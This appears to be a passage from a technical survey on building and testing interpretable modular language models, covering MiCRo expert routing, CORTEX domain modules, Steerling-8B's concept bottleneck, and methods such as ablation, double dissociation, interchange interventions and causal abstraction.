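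The other explanation is that the router may send both kinds of story in the usual theory-of-mind test to the same experts. The test compares stories about a person's false belief with stories about something like an out-of-date photograph, and the social expert may show little difference between them if both are routed the same way. Routing could also have helped the tests that succeeded. If the router sends sentences to the language expert more often than made-up words, that expert's units will respond differently to the two, whatever they compute. A localiser can therefore partly remeasure differences in routing. Forcing both conditions through the same expert would separate the effect of routing from that of the units' computations.

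### What a routing display shows

Suppose the model is given this question: "Tom sees 12 biscuits in a tin and leaves. Ana eats 5 of them. How many does Tom expect to find?" The right answer is 12, but the model writes "12 − 5 = 7". The display shows this calculation in the logic expert's colour.

This suggests that the model treated a question about Tom's beliefs as a subtraction. But the display shows only which expert handled a token, not what the expert computed, so the engineer can't tell whether an earlier expert failed to record what Tom believes, or recorded it correctly and the logic expert didn't use it.

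The colours can also be misread. An expert that processes one token helps to predict the next, so the computation that produced "7" took place at the equals sign. If the display colours each token by the expert that processed it, the colour of the "7" shows which expert was used after the mistake.

Each token also passes through an expert in every layer, so a display with one colour per token has to summarise them. AlKhamissi and colleagues use the expert to which the token was routed most often. In the first version they left out the first four layers, which mostly route tokens to the language expert. If 12 layers remain, a token could be routed to the logic expert in 4 of them and to the other three experts in 3, 3 and 2. The token would then appear as "logic" although other experts processed it in 8 of the 12 layers.

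The evidence that routing follows the intended domains is fairly good. Some of it is circular, because GPT-5 wrote the test questions from the same descriptions of brain networks that GPT-4o had used to label the training data. A better check used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for an unrelated study. The more a sentence was about mental states, the more the routers sent it to the social expert. Ratings for physical objects and places correlated with routing to the world expert, and those for grammar with routing to the language expert, mainly in early layers. None of the ratings were suitable for testing the logic expert.

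### Domains and operations

A module labelled `count` performs an operation, so researchers can check whether its output is right. The logic expert covers a domain, a family of tasks that may need many different operations. Researchers can test when the router uses this expert and what fails without it, but they can't measure its module-wise faithfulness because, like the virology module in the previous section, it has no correct output to check against on a particular token.

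Domains are also hard to separate. MiCRo's training data puts physics questions in the logic set and chemistry and biology questions in the world set. GPT-4o's labels may have moved some phrases between sets, but physics and chemistry answers can need the same multiplication. Two experts might then learn to multiply, and an engineer who repaired a fault in one would leave it in the other.

Domains have the advantage of covering any text, whereas nobody has a list of operations for comforting a friend or explaining a joke. They are adequate for finding out roughly what kind of processing an answer relied on, but finding the faulty step in a calculation requires modules assigned to specific operations.

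### CORTEX: letting training choose the weights

In MiCRo, the designer assigns each domain to an expert in advance. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026), a September preprint, fixes only the list of domains, and training determines which weights belong to each. The model stays dense, with no separate experts or router.

The method divides the weight matrices into groups, each covering one attention head or 128 neurons. Each group has seven assignment weights that add up to 1: one for a shared module and one for each of six domains. They all start at 1/7. At each training step, the method then does the following:

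1. It computes a separate gradient for each domain and compares the gradients within each group.
2. If the domains push a group in similar directions, the group's shared weight rises.
3. If one domain pushes the group hard and in a direction of its own, that domain's weight rises.
4. Each domain then updates the group in proportion to the shared weight plus its own weight.

The scores behind steps 2 and 3 are

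u_shared = average of cos(G_p, G_q) over all pairs of domains,

u_k = ‖G_k‖ / Σ‖G‖ − average of cos(G_k, G_q) over the other domains q.

G_k is domain k's gradient for the group, ‖G_k‖ is its size, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If law supplies half of the total gradient and has an average cosine of 0.1 with the other domains, law's score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the group ends up with weights of 0.80 for law, 0.10 for the shared module and 0.02 for each of the other domains, legal text updates the group at 0.90 of the usual strength, and text from each other domain updates it at 0.12.

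CORTEX needs domain labels only during training. Afterwards there is no routing to display, so an engineer has to remove a module and see what changes, as with gradient routing. Removal is also partial, because removing the law module from that group would reduce its weights by only 80 per cent.

#### How selective the modules are

Meng and colleagues trained a small model on six artificial tasks and two versions of the language model Qwen3 on general, code, maths, biomedical, legal and reasoning text. They then removed each domain's module and measured the rise in loss. Their selective lesion score is the rise in loss on the module's own domain minus the average rise on the other domains. As a control, they trained networks with fixed random assignments.

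| Model | Assignment | Rise in loss, own domain | Rise in loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Random | 0.0097 | 0.0086 |
| 160M | CORTEX | 0.1901 | 0.0064 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 0.0374 | 0.0108 |
| Qwen3-8B | CORTEX | 0.1557 | 0.0106 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.0298 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3-32B | CORTEX | 0.1657 | 0.0059 |

The modules are selective. In a further control, the researchers shuffled the assignments within each matrix of a trained network and removed the same amount of weight. The selective lesion score fell by about 70 per cent, so most of the effect depends on the particular groups formed during training.

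However, the modules don't contain most of what the model knows about their domains. The 8B model's average loss was 1.73. Removing a domain's module raised it to about 1.89 on that domain, close to the 1.87 of an ordinary dense model with the same training data. So without its law module, the model probably still handles legal text about as well as an ordinary model. The model therefore fails the first condition for traceability, that no other part performs the module's function.

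A second metric is less convincing than the removal tests. It measures how much can be inferred about a gradient's domain from the module it falls in, with a maximum of about 1.79 for six equal domains. The 160M model scored 1.46 with CORTEX and 1.39 with random assignments, even though removing the random modules had almost no selective effect. The 1.39 is also hard to reconcile with the metric's definition, because random assignments spread each group over several modules, and a rough calculation suggests that they should score well below 1.

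On the artificial tasks, CORTEX answered 97.6 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 90.1 per cent for the dense model. Both Qwen3 models had a lower loss than their dense counterparts in all six domains. But each training step took 18 to 24 per cent longer and needed 1.46 to 2.30 times as much memory per processor.

#### Operations treated as domains

The artificial tasks are operations, and some of them combine others. LOOKUP uses a fixed rule to turn three letters into a digit. For example, it turns BAD into 3. REVERSE→LOOKUP reverses the letters first, so BAD becomes DAB, which gives 7. LOOKUP→ADD adds the results of two lookups. A module network would build the last two tasks from modules for REVERSE, LOOKUP and ADD.

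CORTEX instead gives each of the six tasks its own module. If the LOOKUP module performed the lookup wherever the network needed one, removing it should also harm the two combined tasks. The published averages suggest that this hardly happens. Six modules with five other tasks each make 30 pairs, and their average rise in loss was 0.0064, or about 0.19 in total. In four of those pairs, the removed module's operation is part of the other task. Even if those four accounted for the whole total, they would average 0.048 each, a quarter of the effect on a module's own task. (They could be higher only if some removals improved other tasks.)

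The common operations might be in the shared module, or the network might have learned them several times. Either way, the label "LOOKUP" describes the examples that trained the module, not a step that the rest of the network relies on. A LOOKUP module that the other tasks did rely on would get a worse selective lesion score, because removing it would harm three tasks instead of one. A designer who wants reusable operations should therefore not use this score to choose between networks.

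## Passing every prediction through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit stands for one concept a person would recognise, and the network computes its answer from those units. The labels apply to individual numbers, whereas CORTEX and MiCRo attach one label to a large set of weights. The designer trains each unit to match labelled examples, so this is another form of supervision on module outputs. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classification in 2020.

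Suppose a network identifies birds in photographs, and its bottleneck has units for "red breast" and "hooked beak". Given a photograph of a robin, these units output 0.9 and 0.1. The last layer gives "robin" a weight of 5 for a red breast and −3 for a hooked beak, so the score for "robin" is 5 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 4.2. A person can see which concept mattered, and can change the 0.9 to 0 to see what the network would predict without it.

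### Extra information inside a named unit

A concept unit can hide extra information in its decimals, like the invoice reader that could output 30.02. Suppose two species both have red breasts, and no other concept in the bottleneck separates them. If the designer trains the whole network together, the unit for "red breast" can learn to output 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for the other. A last layer that computes 100 × (x − 0.92) can then tell them apart, because it gets −1 for the first and +1 for the second. A person would read both values as "red breast", and the unit would pass any test of whether it detects red breasts.

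Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a technical report on a language model with a concept bottleneck, gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An engineer could correctly calculate the unit's effect on the output, but the label would explain only part of it.

Koh and colleagues address this by giving the last layer the true labels during training instead of the unit's own outputs. The last layer then receives exactly 1 for both species, so it can't learn the code. It also can't tell the species apart until the designer adds a concept that separates them. Another drawback is that the last layer trains only on perfect labels and then has to work with imperfect predictions.

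Guide Labs compromised by using the true labels with a probability that starts at 1 and falls during training. To choose how far it should fall, the company trained two versions of a small model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The probability fell to 0.5 in the first version and to 0 in the second. The two were about equally capable. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept promoted most strongly. The average rating was about 3.7 for the first version and 2.6 for the second.

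The names fitted the units much worse when the prediction error could always reshape them. This is only indirect evidence about leakage, because the ratings cover only the words a concept promotes, not everything its activation encodes. The "sports" unit could promote "football" and "referee", score 5, and still encode gender in the third decimal place of its activation. A direct test would try to predict gender from the activations and compare the result with a prediction from the true labels.

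A designer can also add unnamed units to carry information that the labels don't cover. This should reduce how much of that information leaks into the named units, but it also lets information reach the output without passing through them.

### How Steerling-8B splits its hidden state

Guide Labs used both remedies in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), an outside paper that diagrams the model, calls it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, so it learns to fill in hidden words and can complete a block of 64 tokens in any order. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs also added it to ordinary models that write from left to right.

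The 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state h at each position. The concept module then rewrites it as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε,

where k̂ comes from 33,732 known concepts with names, û comes from 101,196 unknown concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û. Each known concept has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. The unknown concepts work in the same way, with activations uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ.

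The output layer scores each possible token y by multiplying h̄ by a vector W_y. Because this step is linear, the score splits into separate contributions:

score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y.

If a concept called "Risk and Danger" has an activation of 0.8, and the product of its vector with the vector for the word "risk" is 2.5, the concept adds 2.0 to the score for "risk". The final model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token, so an engineer has at most 160 contributions to read, plus the remainder.

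### Where the names come from

Nobody could label a trillion tokens with 33,732 concepts by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work:

1. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, read 44 million short passages and gave each one about 10 to 15 tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups, and a filter removed about 17,000 incoherent ones.
3. Mistral-Small named the remaining groups, and the company merged near-duplicates. Most of the resulting concepts are topics, but there are also a few for tone, references to demographic groups, and alignment.
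4. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts, and labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

Errors can enter at each step. When Mistral-Small rated the labels from step 4 on new passages, the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present. Mistral-Small was also used in building the system, though people who checked small samples from the earlier steps gave slightly higher scores.

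The company also showed annotators only the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases and called 17 per cent incoherent. In a second round with 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

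This is good evidence that the names describe the groups of passages. But the annotators saw nothing that Steerling-8B had computed, so the study can't show that the units inside the model match the names.

### Training the units to match

Each label says that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not at which word. Training therefore combines a concept's activations over all the tokens in the passage:

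P(concept appears) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

If two tokens have an activation of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An activation near 1 on any single token is enough to satisfy the label. The unit for "dessert" could respond to "Alice" in "Alice likes ice cream" without any penalty from this part of the training. A trace can therefore link the right concept to the wrong word. Guide Labs reports contributions for whole passages, which avoids some of this problem.

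The training objective has three other terms. The first is the usual error in predicting words. The second trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out of h. The third penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts. During the main training run, this penalty changed only the unknown part, so it did not remove extra information from the labelled units.

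*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, reports that the model detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2 per cent. AUC is the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than a passage without it. Even a high AUC can leave many false alarms if a concept is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 passages contain a concept, then at 96.2 per cent about 380 of the other 9,990 would, on average, score higher than a passage that contains it. Some of those 380 might also contain the concept, since the automatic labels miss some instances.

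### How much passes through the named concepts

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the final model's predictions, but this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together:

share = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|).

The company gives no separate figure for the named concepts. Their share could be small, because training pushes the unnamed concepts to supply whatever the named ones don't. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unnamed concepts that people could interpret afterwards, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.

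The formula also ignores the signs of the contributions. If the named concepts add 10 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 10 and the remainder adds 2, the concepts' combined share is 20/22, or 91 per cent. But their contributions cancel out, so the net score of 2 equals the remainder's contribution.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the first design, which had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Guide Labs later trained small models with and without a remainder, and the one without it was clearly less capable. It scored about 31 per cent on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which guessing scores 25 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the model with a remainder. Steerling-8B therefore has a remainder. Guide Labs found that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect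 on several benchmarks, which suggests that the two kinds of concept together provide most of the information needed for those tasks.

### What the model can do

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models on seven benchmarks. The last column here leaves out the GSM8K word problems.

| Model | Training computation, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score (%) | Average without GSM8K (%) |
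|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The company says Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of these models on average and outperforms those trained with comparable computation. The first claim is roughly right, but the second leaves out LLaDA, also a diffusion model, which scored 10 points higher with about as much computation as Llama 2 and DeepSeek.

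The lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K. Steerling-8B's score on that test rose from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent after a final stage of training with much more mathematics and code, so the gain probably came more from the training data than from the concept module. Most of the other models' scores come from their own reports, so the test conditions may differ.

Comparing the same model with and without the module is a better way to measure how much the module worsens prediction. Guide Labs did this with much smaller models and found a small increase in prediction error that didn't grow with scale. But the largest ordinary models in that comparison used several hundred times less computation than Steerling-8B, so any estimate for 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

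### Suppressing a concept and adding one

To suppress a concept, Guide Labs pushes the hidden state away from its vector and also lowers the scores of words associated with it. Simply subtracting the concept's effect would promote unrelated words. If a publishing concept adds 2 to the score for "publisher" and −1 to the score for "problem", removing both effects makes "problem" more likely. The method therefore subtracts only the positive effects:

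new score(v) = old score(v) − s · max(0, e · W_v),

where e is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, v is a word and s is the strength of the suppression.

The published evidence for suppression is limited. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) demonstrated an earlier method, which sets the concept's activation to zero, on one prompt about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit. A larger trial of the newer method would need careful interpretation because the method directly lowers the scores of related words. Those words should become rarer even if the concept had nothing to do with why the model chose them. The model might still use its knowledge of tenancy law and express it in other words.

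The larger experiments instead tested adding a concept to text that wouldn't otherwise mention it. Nguyen tried 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model's rating of how strongly the text expressed the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the rating of writing quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

Guide Labs later ran a similar test with 72 concepts and compared the results with those from describing the concept in the prompt. Both ratings go from 0 to 2, and the combined score is low if either rating is low.

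| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final training stage, description in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before the final training stage, concept added internally | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the final training stage, concept added internally | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Adding the concept internally expressed it more strongly but made the writing worse, so overall it was no better than asking in the prompt.

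When Guide Labs added each concept's vector in earlier layers before the final training stage, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The model had never encountered such additions in training. Guide Labs then trained it to activate a concept when its vector was added and to produce words typical of that concept. This improved the scores but made them weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because a model can learn to respond to an added concept without having relied on it before.

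### Do the labels describe what drives the answer?

Guide Labs trained the activations to match labels and then uses those same activations to explain the model. This is risky because the model may learn to produce the expected activations while computing its answers in some other way. The "Risk and Danger" concept would then be active in every passage about risk but have little influence on what the model wrote.

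The formula for the scores includes every activation, but that doesn't rule this out. The remainder is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to h, as Guide Labs notes in an appendix. Suppose a word's score is 7, with 3 from the named concepts, 3 from the unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. If both sets of concepts were replaced with random, meaningless ones that contributed −20 and 5, the remainder would contribute 22 and the total would still be exactly 7.

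Editing the concepts has a similar limitation, because the formula predicts the new score correctly only if the remainder stays fixed. If an engineer sets the named concepts to zero and keeps the remainder at 1, the score falls from 7 to 4, as predicted. If the software recalculates the remainder after the edit, the remainder rises from 1 to 4 and the score stays at 7.

Training discouraged the model from relying on the remainder by randomly dropping part of it, at a rate of 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent in the final stage. Removing the remainder altogether also has only a small effect, so the predictions probably depend on the concepts as a whole. This doesn't show how much the named concepts matter. An engineer could measure that by exchanging the named activations between unrelated passages, leaving everything else fixed, and checking how much worse the predictions became.

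If the objection means that the names are arbitrary, it is probably too strong. The AUC shows that the units usually respond to the right passages, and the words they promote fit their names fairly well, with an average rating of 3.77 out of 5 in the final model. But many of the 33,732 labels could still be bad despite that average, and a unit can do well on both tests while leaking.

Even a correct concept name may explain little about the output. In one example, the prompt is "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" and the model outputs advice to spread the money. The concepts listed for part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the text's subject and how it addresses the reader, but they don't explain why the advice was against putting everything into one stock, and much the same list could accompany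 the opposite advice.

Any reasoning took place in the 32 layers before the concept module. Ismail and colleagues describe a way to estimate which words in the prompt activated a concept, but this doesn't reveal the steps between those words and the concept. Guide Labs acknowledges that its guarantee covers specific questions about attribution and doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable.

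Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* describes tracing a piece of text to the training documents that "shaped" it, but the technical report says that the system retrieves similar passages and doesn't estimate whether they influenced the output.

Nearly all of these results come from Guide Labs itself. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, replaced concept activations in Steerling-8B with chosen values, and tried other methods on the ordinary language model Qwen 2.5. It concludes that such methods can't correct a model's errors, even when the internal representations are almost perfect. That counts against the claim that readable concepts let an engineer control the model, but it doesn't show whether the concepts are named correctly. The study also describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8 per cent are, so some medical errors may have no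 matching concept to change.

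## Testing whether a module does what its label says

A label such as "logic" or "Risk and Danger" is a claim about what a module computes, and it can be wrong even if the designer trained the module for that purpose. An engineer can test the claim in six steps, each of which can reveal failures that the earlier steps miss.

### Step 1: compare the module's output with the correct one

The engineer runs the network on examples where the module's correct output is known and counts the module's errors. The F1 scores for `find` and `filter` came from such a test.

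The engineer should check each module's output against the input that module received. Otherwise, in the invoice system, a correct adder would fail because of the reading module's mistakes, and an adder that had learned to correct those mistakes would pass.

A pass shows that the module's output is accurate enough on those examples, but the rest of the network may still ignore that output, and it may carry extra information. Modules that cover a domain have no correct output to compare with, so testing them has to start at step 2.

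### Step 2: ablate the module

Ablation means switching the module off and measuring what changes. If accuracy on the module's assigned function falls, the network was using the module for something, so other parts weren't performing that function entirely without it. The drop doesn't show what the module contributed, because removing the part that recognises digits would harm arithmetic as much as removing the part that adds. If accuracy doesn't fall, the module may be unnecessary, or other parts may have compensated for its absence, which the next section covers.

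Researchers can switch a module off in several ways, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose a module outputs a single number that ranges from 8 to 12 and averages 10, and the next module subtracts 10 to measure how unusual the value is.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. The next module gets −10, five times further from normal than anything it met in training.
- Mean ablation sets the output to 10. The next module gets 0, which tells it that nothing is unusual.
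- Resample ablation uses the output from another input chosen at random, say 12. The next module gets +2, which is a normal value but false for this input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the module carried about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value gives wrong information to later parts of the network, or contradicts what they receive from elsewhere. All three methods delete the same information, so they differ only in how much they spoof.

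Zeroing is especially risky in a transformer, because later parts all read from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their usual range. Replacing a module's output with its average usually avoids this, but if the module outputs 0 for "no" and 20 for "yes", the average might be 10, a value the rest of the network has never received.

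Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the same constant on every input, and choosing the constant that does the least damage. This constant carries no information about any particular input, so any extra damage from zeroing must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as averaging. On this task, most of the damage measured with the usual methods came from spoofing.

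The best constant can instead make the module look less important than it is, for example by pushing the network towards "yes" when 90 per cent of the answers are "yes".

The choice of ablation method doesn't always matter much. In an image model, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no statistically significant difference between zeroing and averaging, and resampling was only slightly worse. In the language model RoBERTa, resampling did the least damage when applied to more than 75 per cent of the neurons. So an engineer can't assume that one method always does the least damage, and should distrust a conclusion that holds under only one. Zeroing is easiest to defend for modules that were regularly switched off during training, like those in GRAM, because the rest of the network was trained to work without them.

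### Step 3: look for a double dissociation

Suppose ablating two modules gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | Arithmetic questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 75 |
| Without the logic module | 30 | 72 |
| Without the social module | 78 | 40 |

Removing the logic module lowers scores by 50 points on arithmetic and 3 on social questions. Removing the social module lowers them by 35 points on social questions and only 2 on arithmetic (last row), which makes the pattern a double dissociation. The second removal rules out the explanation that arithmetic is fragile and any damage would harm it, which the first result alone would allow.

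Selectivity puts each result into one number:

selectivity = (own drop − other drop) / (own drop + other drop).

This is (50 − 3) / (50 + 3) = 0.89 for the logic module and (35 − 2) / (35 + 2) = 0.89 for the social module.

Now suppose that the network without the logic module had scored 30 on arithmetic and 28 on social questions. The drops are 50 and 47, and selectivity is 3/97, or 0.03. Arithmetic has fallen as far as before, so an engineer who tested only arithmetic would have passed the module, even though removing it does general damage. The module may do something that every question needs, such as interpreting the question, or the ablation may have disrupted everything downstream. Repeating the test with a different kind of ablation would help distinguish these explanations. If guessing scores 25 per cent, neither score could have fallen much further, which also makes the two drops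 hard to compare.

Selectivity doesn't measure the size of the drops. A module also scores 0.89 if removing it lowers accuracy by 1 point on its own task and 0.06 points on the other, although the module hardly matters to either. The score can exceed 1 if removing the module improves accuracy on the other task. Small drops may also be noise, since an accuracy of 75 per cent measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Papers should therefore always report the drops next to the score.

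*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses an index that preserves the size of the drops. The index is the smaller of the two own drops minus the larger of the two other drops, with negative results set to 0. For the table above, it is 35 − 3 = 32 points, or 0.32. With the general damage, 35 − 47 = −12, so the index is 0.

They applied it to small networks that had each learned 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In one type of network, removing the neurons most associated with each task gave an index of 0.00. They then looked for directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons, and removed those instead. The index was 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they didn't. The two functions could therefore be partly separated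 by using directions, but not by dividing up the neurons.

An index of 0.00 would still be a failure for a designated module made of neurons, because the designer labeled those neurons and not a direction found later.

A double dissociation doesn't show what each module computes, and good modules can fail to produce one. Another task was to compare two stimuli separated by a delay, which needs the same comparison plus memory. Removing a perfect comparison module would harm both comparison tasks because both use it. A reusable LOOKUP module would have scored badly in CORTEX for the same reason. The engineer should choose tasks that share no steps, or predict the whole pattern of drops in performance before running the test.

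### Step 4: swap in an output from another input

In an interchange intervention, the engineer runs the network on one input, replaces a module's output with the one it gave for a second input, and checks whether the answer changes as it should if the label is correct. Suppose the first invoice lists 20 and 50, and the second lists 10 and 40. The engineer copies the reader module's first amount from the second run into the first. If the adder relies on the reader, the total should change from 70 to 60. If it stays at 70, the adder is getting the amount from somewhere else.

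This test is stricter than ablation because the label has to predict a particular new answer, not just that the answer will get worse. It also works on outputs that nobody can read, since the engineer only has to copy them. The editing test in *Vis2State* used the same idea with values that the researchers changed.

The swap has to leave something from the first input in place. If the adder gets all its information from the reader and the engineer copies the reader's entire output, the network will return the second invoice's total, 50. Any network with this wiring would do the same, whatever the reader passes on.

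Swaps that should change nothing can help find leakage. The engineer can replace the reader's output with its output for a different supplier's invoice that lists the same amounts. If the total changes, the output contains something other than the amounts.

If a module passes the test, the network uses its output in the way the label describes for the inputs tested. Another module could still hold a copy of the same information that has no effect while the first module is working.

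### Step 5: probe the other modules

To look for copies, the engineer trains a probe on each of the other modules to try to recover what the tested module is supposed to compute. Modules that receive its output will contain this information anyway, so the engineer checks the ones that shouldn't need it.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because the probe can do some of the computation itself. If a probe recovers the sum from the social module 90 per cent of the time and from an untrained copy of that module 88 per cent of the time, training has added very little. If the difference is large, the engineer can repeat the swaps on the social module to see whether the network uses the sum found there.

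If every probe fails, the engineer can rule out only a copy that these probes could have detected. Cloud and colleagues ran a demanding version of this check by training decoders on each half of a code.

This step is worth doing even after a clear double dissociation. Saha and colleagues found that activity outside their two task-specific parts could also contain task-relevant information, though that information seemed to be shared or redundant.

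### Step 6: repeat on unfamiliar inputs

A label can match a module's behaviour on every familiar example just because two properties always occur together, as shape and colour did in Mascharka and colleagues' training scenes.

The engineer should therefore write test questions that separate features that occurred together in the training data, then repeat the earlier steps on them and not just measure the final accuracy. For the logic module, one set of questions could be social but full of numbers, such as whether someone who owes a friend 40 pounds is likely to feel embarrassed. Another could require arithmetic but contain no digits, such as sharing three dozen eggs among four people. If removing the module worsens the answers to the first set but not the second, "digits" is a more accurate label for it than "logic".

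This rules out only the shortcuts that the engineer thought to vary.

### Causal abstraction

The steps so far test one module at a time. Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a whole network implements a stated procedure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it with three ingredients:

1. A procedure consists of variables, with rules for computing each one from others.
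2. Each variable has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap. Neurons outside every group are ignored.
3. A translation τ turns the activations of each group into a value of its variable.

The procedure is an abstraction of the network if, for every change i to the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the procedure,

τ(network after i) = procedure after ω(i).

Changing the network and then translating the result has to give the same values as making the corresponding change in the procedure.

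Geiger and colleagues give a worked example of a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The procedure computes two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and then checks whether the two are equal. For this example, they wrote the weights of a small network by hand and assigned four neurons to each variable.

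For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The test then replaces the values of the four neurons for the first pair with their values from a run on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match. Both variables are now false, so the procedure predicts True, and the network does output True.

With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Replacing the values of both groups of neurons, each with its values from a separately chosen input, gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations of inputs. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies that the network matches the procedure.

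Trained networks rarely match the procedure exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the procedure predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes 100 per cent accuracy as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate.

The score needs a baseline, because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. If the shapes are random, two inputs agree on whether the first pair matches 5/9 of the time. A network that solved the task would therefore score 56 per cent even if swapping those neurons never changed its output. A separate score for the swaps that should change the answer is more informative.

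Interchange interventions can test whether a network represents an algorithm's intermediate steps, which accuracy alone does not measure. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested the language model BERT on pairs of artificial sentences, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A known algorithm produces the labels, so researchers can compare the network with an exact procedure. BERT reached about 90 per cent accuracy, but according to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), interchange interventions showed that it only partly represented one of the algorithm's intermediate steps, the relation between matching phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread".

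That paper proposes training the network on the swaps, so that it learns to represent the missing step. This is another way to assign a function to chosen neurons. Anyone who uses this method has to keep some swaps out of training, or the test will only measure how well the network learned the swaps it was trained on.

### Mappings flexible enough to make any network pass

Researchers who study an ordinary network don't know in advance which neurons hold a variable. They usually train an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, then any network that solves a task can pass as an implementation of any procedure for that task. Their other assumptions are fairly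 mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- For every answer, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.
- The network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order.

Under these conditions, a network can pass the test even if it never carries out the procedure, because a powerful enough map can carry it out instead. The activations still identify the whole input, so the map can compute from them what the procedure would answer after the swap. It can then convert back to a pattern of activations that produces that answer.

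The experiments suggest this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer on a version of the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence disappeared. The most complex maps even reached an accuracy above 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

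They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The procedure checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

These maps weren't just memorising sentences, because they worked on test sentences they hadn't been trained on. But their accuracy was low when the test used names absent from their training data. Step 6 would probably have revealed this weakness.

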